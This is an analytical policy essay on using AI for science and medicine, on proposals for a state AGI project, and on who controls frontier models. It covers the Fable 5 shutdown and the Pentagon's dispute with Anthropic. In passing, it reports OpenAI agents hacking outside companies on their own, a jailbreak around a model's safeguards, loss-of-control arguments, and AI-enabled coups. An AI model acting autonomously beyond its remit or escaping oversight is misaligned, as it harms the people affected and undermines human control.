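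Doubling research productivity in ten years is also more ambitious than it sounds. It requires growth of about 7% a year, but Bloom, Jones and their co-authors found that research productivity in the United States has been halving roughly every 13 years. If that trend continued without AI, research productivity would fall to 59% of its present level in a decade. To double it instead, AI would have to make research about 3.4 times as productive as it would otherwise be.

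Smaller targets are easier to check. One project led by Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, aims to cut the design time for certain chips from months to minutes. Another should free hundreds of hours a year for research at a facility that produces rare isotopes, ExecutiveGov reports. The department could verify both within a year or two. Checking the target for nuclear reactors would take much longer, because someone would have to build and run a reactor to show that it was faster and cheaper.

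None of these measures would show what the mission itself had contributed, since scientists would be using commercial AI anyway. The department is unusually well placed to find out, because with more than 5,000 proposals and 297 projects, it must have rejected many that were almost as good as those it accepted. Comparing the later work of teams just above and just below the cut-off would give a much better estimate than counting successes. Choosing at random among equally good proposals in the next round would be better still.

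### Scientific results so far

The Genesis Mission does not yet have a well-documented scientific discovery that is clearly its own. According to Black Engineer's *Genesis Mission highlights research advancements*, the department marked the mission's first anniversary by citing the number of proposals and the teams working in all 50 states, but it named no finding. The executive order requires a yearly report to the president on "measurable scientific advances", and the first report was due by November 24. If the department publishes it, the mission's results should be easier to judge.

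One year is too short to expect much. The department chose the first projects in July and announced $159 million for 12 of the larger ones only in October. The biggest project, a $60 million effort on nuclear energy, will run for three years. So far, the mission has mostly produced tools for later research, including the platform, cleaned-up datasets and some workflows in which supercomputers run and adjust experiments by themselves.

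The mission's contribution will be hard to measure even when results arrive. The 26 original challenges drew largely on research already under way at the national laboratories, so some successes would have happened without the mission. For instance, a new reactor design from Idaho National Laboratory might owe more to computer models the laboratory began developing years earlier than to the mission.

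## The case for and against a government project to build superhuman AI

The Genesis Mission gives scientists AI tools, many of them from companies. A national AI project would go further and build a more capable general system than anyone has now. Supporters mostly justify it on security grounds, and in their proposals they treat cures and clean energy as secondary or leave them out.

### Five proposals

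The most official proposal is the top recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. They want Congress to fund a race to superhuman AI, which they call AGI and define as AI that would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating", which makes suppliers fill those orders before others.

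The recommendation does not mention medicine or science. When Axios (2025) asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, commissioner Michael Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. His answer did not address whether anyone could control it. The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication on AI and geopolitics, called the commission's evidence for a race "threadbare".

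In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the leading companies to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a single effort under something like a defence contract. He imagines a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site, and superhuman AI being used first for military defence. Companies would develop civilian uses after the most dangerous period, as they did with nuclear power and passenger jets. The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened 15 years after physicists achieved the first controlled chain reaction in 1942, and a similar delay with AI could leave patients waiting years for medical benefits.

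In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, published in Lawfare, Chessen and Martell (2025) propose an Apollo-style public programme that puts civilian uses first. It would focus on health care, personalised education, better government services and cyber defence. It would also build a national store of data, expand electricity supply and help small businesses adopt AI, much as agricultural extension offices help farmers adopt new methods.

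*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, tentatively proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, which governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Nine countries would found the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would stop training the most advanced models outside it. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone, but it would need the support of at least five other founders for major ones, such as releasing a model. Other countries that agreed not to compete would get cheap access to the AI and a share of the equity.

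*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes a project without the United States. Leicht wrote it in June, after the American government used export controls to shut down the AI model Fable 5 and cut off its allies as a side effect. He argues that if the best AI matters as much as many people think, countries that can't rely on access to it need their own. The most likely members are the European Union, Canada and Australia. Leicht has long been sceptical of such plans, and says readers may take his essay either as a plan or as proof that the idea would never work.

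| Proposal | Promise for health and science | Promise for security |
|---|---|---|
| The commission | None in the recommendation | The United States gets AGI before China |
| Aschenbrenner | Civilian uses, after the dangerous period | Protection from spies, new weapons and uncontrolled AI |
| Chessen and Martell | Better health care and education from the start | Safer AI and less tension with China |
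| Forethought | Cheap access and a share of the profits for other countries | Time to slow down, and no single country in control |
| Leicht | Access that Washington can't cut off | Independence from the United States |

Even Chessen and Martell, who promise the most for health, don't explain how their programme would speed up clinical trials.

The idea also has some support from inside the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said in 2026 that it might have been better if AGI had been a government project. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) describes his view that an elected government should outrank unelected companies. Altman was renegotiating a contract with the Pentagon at the time, so he had a reason to sound deferential. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues from the left that the state should take over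 the companies.

### A two-year lead in computing power

The most concrete benefit anyone has estimated is scale. In July 2025, Epoch AI calculated how much computing power an American project could put into training one model. It assumed a budget like Apollo's at its peak, 0.8% of national output, which is about $244 billion a year. The calculation is:

operations = money × operations per second per dollar × seconds × share of capacity used

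Three years of spending come to $732 billion. Epoch AI subtracts a fifth for costs other than hardware and assumes that chips' performance per dollar rises 30% each year, so the rest buys as much hardware as $780 billion would have bought in 2025. A dollar bought about 22 billion operations per second that year. If the chips run for 100 days at 40% of their capacity, and simpler arithmetic doubles their speed, the total is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

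A second method gives a similar answer. Epoch AI projected how many AI chips American companies would own by the end of 2027 and imagined one project using nearly all of them. The project would have the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Epoch AI's headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹, around 500 times as many as the largest training run at the time had used.

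Epoch AI had expected a run of about this size only at the end of the decade, so the project would be roughly two years ahead. Computing power for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, so a two-year lead means about 16 times as much computing power. Pooling the companies' chips would multiply the largest project's computing power by four or five even without extra money, which would provide about one of the two years.

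A lack of electricity would probably not prevent this. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first.

Several assumptions make the estimate optimistic. Epoch AI assumes ample money and political support, and does not account for a huge new buyer driving up chip prices. A war over Taiwan might lead Congress to start the project, but would also threaten its supply of chips. Engineers normally test new methods on smaller models before a large run, and these tests take time however many chips they have. The project also can no longer meet the estimated date of the end of 2027, because it has not started and the estimate assumes three years of spending.

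A bigger problem for the argument is that private companies already spend on this scale. Epoch AI projected that American companies would spend around $230 billion a year on AI hardware without a national project, nearly as much as the Apollo-sized budget for such a project. The government would mostly redirect computing power that was going to exist anyway. Companies also pool some of this computing power themselves. Leicht notes that Elon Musk's xAI now rents some to Anthropic.

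Supporters can reply that a government has powers companies lack. It could make rivals share their chips, speed up permits for power stations and, as Forethought suggests, promise to buy so many chips that manufacturers would risk building new factories. These are real advantages, though the government could use the last two to help private companies without running its own project.

Pooling also has a drawback that Epoch AI doesn't account for. While chips are training one enormous model, they can't run existing models for laboratories and hospitals. If companies would have built the same system two years later, the project would bring its cures forward by two years at most. That could still save a great many lives. But if trials and factories are the bottleneck, having better AI in 2028 instead of 2030 would bring treatments forward by less than two years.

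### Neglected research, accountability and security

Governments can pay for useful work that no company can sell. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) gives the example of research into how AI models work internally. Companies had little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training models that might be easier to understand but perform worse. Chessen and Martell want public money for alternatives to today's main AI methods, partly in case China finds a better one first. The same reasoning applies to diseases that mainly affect poor people, who can't pay enough to attract companies.

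This is a good argument for public funding but a weak one for a giant national model. A government that wants a malaria drug can buy access to a commercial model and pay for the laboratory work. It would need to build its own system only if companies refused to sell access, charged far too much or had built nothing good enough.

Accountability is harder to judge. Aschenbrenner argues that something as powerful as a weapon of mass destruction should not be under the command of "a random CEO", and that courts, elections and military law have restrained governments for centuries. A public project could also choose its goals based on how many people they help instead of on profit. But voters can hold a project to account only if they know about it, and neither the vice president nor most of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner wants the Senate to confirm the new project's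 senior officials, which would help, though senators might still learn little about what the AI was doing.

Aschenbrenner's argument about security is stronger. A trained model is a set of files, and a country that steals them gets the model without paying to train it. He thinks no company could keep out Chinese intelligence by itself. Government agencies can vet staff, guard buildings and share what they know about foreign spies. But the Manhattan Project had all of these protections, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed its bomb designs to the Soviet Union. The government could also impose strict security on private companies, as it does on arms manufacturers, and leave them in charge of development. Either way, tight security would make it harder for outside scientists to use the best models.

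The best case for a single project may be safety. Competing companies have a reason to skip tests, since a careful company can lose customers to a careless one. A project with a clear lead could stop for a few months if a model behaved strangely. Forethought values the ability to pause so much that it would accept faster AI progress, which it sees as a drawback, to get it. Most people who want a project for the sake of cures would rather use the lead to get treatments sooner, and a two-year lead couldn't fully serve both purposes.

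Recent events support both sides. Townhall's opinion article *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked outside companies by themselves in July 2026. Over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies then signed a letter calling for slower development, several chief executives agreed, and the companies signed an accord at the White House to let outside evaluators into their laboratories. The hacking shows that companies don't fully control their systems, but the accord shows that they can coordinate to some extent without merging. The accord is voluntary, and nobody yet knows whether the companies will keep to it when doing so becomes expensive.

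### Rivals, loss of control and the nuclear comparison

In their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, oppose a national race to build superhuman AI. They argue that a country would try to stop a rival from building a system that might dominate it. Nolan (2025) explains their alternative, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*. Like nuclear deterrence, it relies on the threat of retaliation. Each country knows that its rivals will sabotage any aggressive bid for sole control of superhuman AI, so none of them tries.

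One reply is that China would fear a superhuman system in a private American data centre just as much. If so, the danger comes from the system, whoever pays for it. But a government that publicly announces a race to AGI makes its intentions much clearer than a company selling subscriptions, and putting all the chips in one place gives a saboteur an easier target. Chessen and Martell think an open, civilian project would look less threatening. That depends on whether Beijing believes the project is open and civilian, and their plan includes military benefits. Forethought would encourage China to join, though not as a founder.

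Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, thinks nobody could control the superhuman AI such a project would build. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he calls the race for AGI a "suicide race". He argues that AI better than people at all thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself very quickly. He expects people to lose control of it because nobody has a reliable way to give such a system human goals, and a race would leave no time to find one.

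Some supporters of a project accept most of this and draw the opposite conclusion. If companies are going to build superhuman AI anyway, they say, one careful project is safer than several hurried ones. This argument holds only if the project replaces the others. An American project that left Chinese laboratories running, or made them hurry, would add a competitor without ending the race. For this reason, Aschenbrenner wants a treaty against the spread of superhuman AI, but he concedes he isn't confident a government project would handle the dangers competently.

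Tegmark also accuses AGI's advocates of using disease and poverty as a pretext for seeking power. The stated aim of the commission's recommendation is American leadership, which gives him some support. The charge is less fair to Chessen and Martell, who describe civilian uses in detail. Bad motives also don't prevent good results. The American military paid for a lot of early work on penicillin to return soldiers to battle, and civilians benefited as well. Motives matter more when a project has to choose between uses. If its chips can search either for cancer drugs or for weaknesses in an enemy's computers, a defence department will probably choose the second.

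The comparison with the atomic bomb can mislead in other ways. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the American government started the bomb project, ran it and understood the science, whereas companies lead in AI. Officials in the 1940s had no bomb industry to take over. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) adds that releasing a model to the public has no nuclear equivalent. A bomb does its damage when a leader orders an attack, but an AI model could do most of its harm after its release, when some of its many users misuse it.

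Gibbons finds the comparison with nuclear weapons useful only as a warning against giving one person too much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. This weakens Aschenbrenner's case for a government chain of command, because a state project modelled on nuclear weapons might only transfer control from a chief executive to a president. Aschenbrenner would answer that a president at least faces elections and courts.

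Bureaucracy could cancel out much of a project's lead. Aschenbrenner himself notes that the atomic project began slowly. After Einstein's warning in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant, and an American committee later ignored a British report on the bomb for months. The government moved quickly only from December 1941. In AI, losing two years would erase the entire advantage Epoch AI calculated. Forethought worries that an international project would be slower still, and that bad decisions could lead to a loss of control. Relying on contractors, as Apollo did, would reduce this problem, but it would also make a state project less different from what companies already do.

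### Would curing disease need superhuman AI?

Anyone who mainly wants cures may not need a superhuman general system. Existing models, with more laboratories, better data and faster trials, might do as much to cure disease.

The best argument for superhuman AI is that many diseases can't be treated because nobody understands them well enough. AI-designed drugs have not yet been shown to do better than other drugs in Phase 2 trials, and running more experiments on the wrong target won't change that. In mathematics, progress came from much better general models. Anthropic's Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, but helped produce the computer-checked proof in November. If better general models bring similar progress in biology, paying to adapt today's models for laboratory work could soon produce outdated systems, like Japan's Fifth Generation computers, which ordinary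 computers overtook.

Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, wrote in November that AI could soon become the greatest contributor to progress in nearly every field and greatly speed up biology, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In the same post, he warned that people might lose control of AI.

The case for existing models begins with the point that superhuman AI would need most of the same things. It would still have to learn from cell datasets that are often too small or messy, and doctors would still have to give its drugs to patients and wait. As a hypothetical example, suppose existing AI can find a certain drug in 2 years and testing takes 8, for a total of 10 years. If superhuman AI finds the drug at once but arrives in 5 years, or in 3 with a state project, the total is 13 or 11 years. Better-organised trials that cut testing to 6 years would bring the total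 with existing AI down to 8.

| Route | Wait for the AI | Discovery | Testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing AI, ordinary trials | 0 years | 2 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| Existing AI, faster trials | 0 years | 2 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| Superhuman AI from companies, ordinary trials | 5 years | 0 years | 8 years | 13 years |
| Superhuman AI from a state project, ordinary trials | 3 years | 0 years | 8 years | 11 years |
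| Superhuman AI from a state project, faster trials | 3 years | 0 years | 6 years | 9 years |

If existing AI can find a drug, waiting for superhuman AI makes sense only if it would cut testing to less than 5 years, perhaps because its drugs worked so well that small trials were enough. For a disease that existing AI can't solve, the first two rows have no total, and the superhuman route's 9 years is far better than never. Nobody knows how many diseases belong in each group, and this uncertainty matters more than the exact number of years.

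Tegmark prefers what he calls "Tool AI", systems that strengthen science, health care and defence without being smarter than people at everything. AlphaFold is an example. Specialised systems are less likely to escape control, but each one needs its own data, and few fields have as much as was available for AlphaFold.

Townhall makes a more political version of the same case. It calls for each leading AI company to use at least 75% of its computing power to serve customers and researchers, a share that one estimate now puts below 40%. It also calls for the government to aim the Genesis Mission at curing cancer before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. That date isn't realistic, because a new drug's Phase 3 trial alone can take 1 to 4 years. The article cites the Navier–Stokes proof as evidence of what AI can do for people, but OpenAI could produce that proof only because it had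 spent heavily on training better models, and the article calls for cutting that spending.

A government could fund both approaches, but the money would have different effects. Companies are racing to build more capable models, so a government that joined them would speed up work that is already happening. Far fewer companies will pay to clean up shared cell data, run trials of drugs that nobody can patent or test whether an early sign of benefit predicts survival. Better data and trials would also be useful whether or not superhuman AI arrives soon, since any future system would use them. The $732 billion in Epoch AI's calculation would fund the National Institutes of Health, the main public sponsor of American medical research, for about 15 years.

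This favours an AI-for-science programme over a national AI project as a way to cure disease, at least while companies keep improving their models and selling access to them. If they stopped, or if a government banned private development because it was too dangerous, a public project might be the only way to get the more capable system. The argument for a state project would then rest on safety, and medicine would be one of the project's uses.

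### US policy in December 2026

The American government has not adopted any of these proposals. Despite its name, the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on October 4, is not a national AI project. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes its job as coordinating federal policy, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not work as an AI research laboratory. The administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI office changed its name in November and kept the same programmes.

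The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported on October 16 that the task force had started work and had told AI companies to report incidents. Its report is therefore due in February 2027 and had not appeared by early December.

On December 3, members of the task force met six companies that had signed the White House accord, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31.

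The report could still recommend a national project, but the task force's charter describes a different approach. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that officials expect industry to keep the main role in managing AI's risks, and that the task force will look for ways to strengthen the government's response under its existing legal powers. Clayton's reasoning resembles the commission's. He says "the risk of not being first is high", but so far the administration is relying on private companies to get there first.

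## How the benefits depend on who controls the systems

The American government has left the most capable AI systems under private control, but in 2026 it showed that it can still decide who uses them. Who controls a system could matter as much to patients as how good the system is.

The benefits of an AI system depend on who controls it, because the controller chooses which problems get computing power, who may use the results, and at what price. A court, a regulator, shareholders or voters may or may not be able to overrule these choices. All of this applies to governments as well as companies, so the argument doesn't by itself favour a state project.

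### Which problems get computing power

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that people with power and money choose which uses of technology to develop, and tend to choose those that suit them. In Britain, spinning and weaving machines transformed textile production from the late 18th century, but most workers' real wages hardly rose for decades. Wages rose faster from the middle of the 19th century, after railways and other new industries had created jobs and while workers were gaining unions and the vote.

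Markets can spread the gains from an invention even when the company behind it only wants profit. The economist William Nordhaus provided strong evidence for this in 2004, when he estimated that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices. But the figure is an average for products that companies chose to make and people could afford to buy, and competition can't lower the price of a drug that nobody develops.

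The shortage of drugs for diseases of poor countries shows the problem. Of the 1,393 new drugs that went on sale between 1975 and 1999, Patrice Trouiller and colleagues found only 16 for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. Charities and governments have since filled part of the gap. The nonprofit Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, for example, revived a compound that a drug company had abandoned in the 1980s and turned it into a pill for sleeping sickness.

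AI could make some projects cheaper without making them profitable. Suppose a malaria drug would earn $300 million but cost $200 million to discover and $400 million to test. A company would lose $300 million on it. If AI made discovery free, the company would still lose $100 million and need a subsidy, but the same public money could now pay for three such drugs instead of one.

A government that controlled the AI might not choose to use it against malaria either. Several of the Genesis Mission's challenges concern nuclear weapons, and people who catch malaria in Nigeria can't vote in American elections.

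### Access to cures

From 1996, combinations of drugs turned HIV from a fatal infection into a manageable one in rich countries. At the end of 2002, about 50,000 of the roughly 4 million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed these drugs were taking them. The treatment had cost more than $10,000 a year. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic version for about $350, but most patients couldn't afford that either. The number of people treated rose quickly only after foreign donors began to pay, especially the United States from 2003.

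Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within the same 5 to 10 years as everyone else. Six years after the HIV drugs arrived, they had reached little more than 1% of the Africans who needed them.

The delay can be much shorter. American regulators approved lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection for six months, in June 2025. The first doses reached Eswatini and Zambia five months later. Its maker, Gilead, had licensed generic manufacturers before the approval, and donors had agreed to buy doses. This required a company willing to license the drug and somebody willing to pay for it, but not a different owner.

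### AlphaFold and patents

Google DeepMind released the code of AlphaFold 2 in 2021, and since early 2022 companies and academics have been able to use the model for free. AlphaFold 3, which appeared in May 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs, and is therefore worth more to drug companies. At first, scientists could use it only through a website that limited the number of predictions per day and prohibited commercial use. Many protested that they couldn't check the published results without the code.

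DeepMind released the code that November. Academics still have to ask Google for the trained model, and companies may not use it. DeepMind, which had shared the tool more freely when it was less valuable, had said it needed to balance access for scientists against the business of its sister company, Isomorphic Labs.

However, the restrictions soon mattered less because DeepMind had published a description of how AlphaFold 3 worked. In November 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, a model with similar accuracy that anyone could use commercially. Whoever controls a system has much less power over access when others know enough to build a substitute, but a secret national project would publish less than DeepMind did.

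A patent lets a company control a drug's price for up to 20 years from the application. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2022 that American law requires a human inventor. In November 2025 the US patent office told its examiners to treat AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. A chemist who uses AI to design a molecule can therefore still get a patent, but a molecule that an AI conceived entirely alone might not qualify. Anyone could then copy the molecule, which could keep its price low, but companies might not pay for its trials, and public funding would matter more.

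AI might also lower drug prices by helping rivals find other molecules that act on the same target. Gilead launched its hepatitis C drug Sovaldi in December 2013 at $84,000 a course. A year later AbbVie began selling a competing treatment, and Gilead's average discount on its hepatitis C drugs rose from 22% in 2014 to 46% in 2015.

### The Fable 5 shutdown

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everybody. Its older models stayed available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American export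 control on a particular frontier model.

The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen the technique used to find only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but the letter gave no details that outsiders could use to judge it.

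The legal basis was doubtful. The department used a private notice that tells a company it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the notice cited a rule about military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, yet applied to foreigners from every country. The notice also treated using the model as an export of technology, although users see only the model's answers, never its code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

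The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on those answers. Harvard Law Review compares this real risk to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, which is also possible with enough work. Yet the rules don't count sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

A legal technology company sued on June 23. A week later the government lifted the controls, and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026), "trusted" American organisations had regained access to Mythos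 5 the week before.

The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, so it probably did little harm to research. A laboratory in Germany could have gone back to an older model in the meantime. A permanent order would be much more serious, and companies abroad now have to plan for one. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the department can withdraw access again, and that government concerns also forced OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages.

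Few officials had to agree to the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control agency, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed it and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also discussed President Trump's June order, which asks companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, but Kessler said companies now know that his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part.

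Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe model if the legal process is clear and fair. A model that helps criminals break into hospitals could lead to deaths, and a court ruling that takes months might come too late. A better process would let the government act quickly but require it to show its evidence to a judge soon afterwards.

Europeans disagreed about how to respond. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to build its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought it couldn't compete with models like Fable 5. He thought it should instead secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by trade threats, as The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports. A contract with Anthropic alone would not have helped in June, because Anthropic had to obey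 the order, so Europe would need a promise from the American government.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the other major case of 2026, the government wanted more access to a private system for itself. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic make its model Claude available for "all lawful uses". According to a court filing by Anthropic, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company gave up all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

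In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. No American company had publicly received this label before, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). Defense contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and Anthropic's executives estimated the company might lose billions of dollars.

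In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation, ruling that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech. But on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic could train its restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon had reason to fear that a defence system using it might not work when needed. The dissenting judge thought that Congress had written the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that it didn't cover an American company that is open about its safety rules.

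Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. The government opposed the request on November 18, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The case is still pending nine months after the designation.

An army can't easily depend on a weapon whose supplier decides when it will work, but citizens have good reason to want somebody to refuse to help with mass surveillance. The Pentagon could have bought a different model without punishing Anthropic, though the majority accepted that Claude might still have reached the Pentagon's systems through contractors.

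Two disputes under one president are limited evidence, but they show that the American government, without owning any AI, can cut off users at home and abroad and penalise a company that sets limits on its products. Public ownership would therefore add less control than it might seem to. Its main effect would be to remove a separate company that can refuse or sue.

### Five models of ownership

| Model | Who decides | Who gains | How it could fail |
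|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated private companies | Executives and boards, within the law | Shareholders, customers and the governments that tax them | Regulators act too slowly, or companies capture them |
| Nationalisation | The head of government and the officials in charge | Citizens of one country, if their leaders share the benefits | Leaders favour military uses, and nobody outside can refuse |
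| International body | Member governments | Member countries, and others they choose to supply | Members argue, secrets leak and rivals carry on |
| Open global investment | A company's board and shareholders, subject to its host government | Investors worldwide, and governments that tax them | The host government breaks its promises, and people without savings own nothing |
| Public wealth fund | The companies, or the government too if the fund can vote | Citizens, through payments or public services | The shares earn little, or the state protects profits at the expense of safety |

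A government can have a lot of control over a company it doesn't own. The US government owns no part of Lockheed Martin, which makes fighter jets, but it is the company's main customer, vets its staff and puts inspectors in its factories. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) uses defence companies as an example of how a government can get the technology it needs without nationalisation. He also points out that if AI improves very quickly, ordinary regulation may be too slow, and officials would then have to work with the company continuously.

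In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the state should take over the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He calls this a question of who is sovereign, and says a few untrustworthy billionaires shouldn't control what he considers a weapon of mass destruction. He would use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives government orders priority.

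The law probably doesn't go that far. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry in 1952, and the following year Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse. Ackerman acknowledges these limits in an earlier Forever Wars article, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, and hopes that companies that need a bailout would have to accept harsh terms. The US Constitution also requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property.

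Ackerman wants democratic control, but the act gives power to the president. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, objects from the right that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Sacks fears the United States could end up with a Chinese-style system of social control. The Fable 5 order and the Pentagon dispute give people on the left reason to share some of that concern.

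An international body would avoid giving all the power to one president, and its members could agree to supply poorer countries cheaply. Bostrom doubts that it could keep its work secret with staff from all over the world. It also wouldn't end competition by itself. For example, the Soviet Union responded to Intelsat, an international satellite organization, by setting up a rival network, Intersputnik.

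Bostrom would keep companies in charge but let people and governments everywhere buy shares. Some shares might carry more votes than others, and one country's holding might be limited to about 20%. The host government could still block dangerous products but would promise not to seize the company or impose punitive taxes on it. He expects foreign investors, including people in rival countries, to have less reason to race against or sabotage a company they partly own.

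Bostrom supports this by comparing Gini coefficients, which range from 0 if everybody owns the same amount to nearly 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is about 0.90 to 0.92. For a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else, it would be 0.96, because about 96% of the world's people would have no stake. By this measure, even the very unequal stock market is fairer to the world than American nationalisation would be.

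The comparison is useful, but it measures ownership rather than access to the AI or to medicines. A national project could sell treatments cheaply abroad, while a company with shareholders in every country could charge as much as possible. Owning shares would not have helped foreigners against the Fable 5 order either. Bostrom recognises that a host government might restrict sales. He suggests putting data centres in several countries, or letting a group of countries jointly switch off the company's computers if the host breaks its promises. A government that considers AI vital to its security is unlikely to accept such a switch.

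A public wealth fund would share the profits more directly. OpenAI proposed one in April 2026 in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, and The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that citizens would receive payments from it. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much more radical version, in which the largest AI companies would give half their stock to a public fund that would also get votes and seats on their boards. Three days later, President Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies, but he didn't say how large.

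Small government stakes in AI companies would pay people very little at present. Suppose the leading companies were worth a combined $3 trillion and paid out 4% of that each year. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, mentions reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5%. A stake of that size in all the companies would bring in $6 billion a year, or about $18 per American. Sanders's 50% stake would bring in about $175 per American. Alaska's fund, which invests the state's oil revenue, paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. Payments from AI would grow with the companies, but some of them make no profit yet. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, according to documents cited by Lichtenberg.

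A public fund with non-voting shares in AI companies would give people money but no say over which diseases get computing power. With voting shares, the state could change those priorities, but it would then profit from the companies it regulates and might hesitate to delay a lucrative model or demand cheaper drugs. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) rejects the idea of such a fund, citing Facebook, whose dominance seemed permanent until teenagers lost interest. Today's leading AI companies may also fall behind, but leaving a social network is easier than replacing an AI system that runs laboratories or an army.

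In Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), the economist Peter Dorman proposes another way to separate ownership from both profit and the state. He suggests placing AI under purpose trusts, whose trustees would have to serve a stated public aim. Each trust could have its own aim, so one might put medical research first. This would suit research on neglected diseases well, but a trust that gave up profit could struggle to raise the billions needed to train leading models.

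### Unchecked power and the danger of racing

In all these models, one group could gain more power than anyone could restrain. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, examines this danger. Leaders who try to seize power illegally have always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and those people can refuse. If AI could do their work, their ability to refuse would offer less protection.

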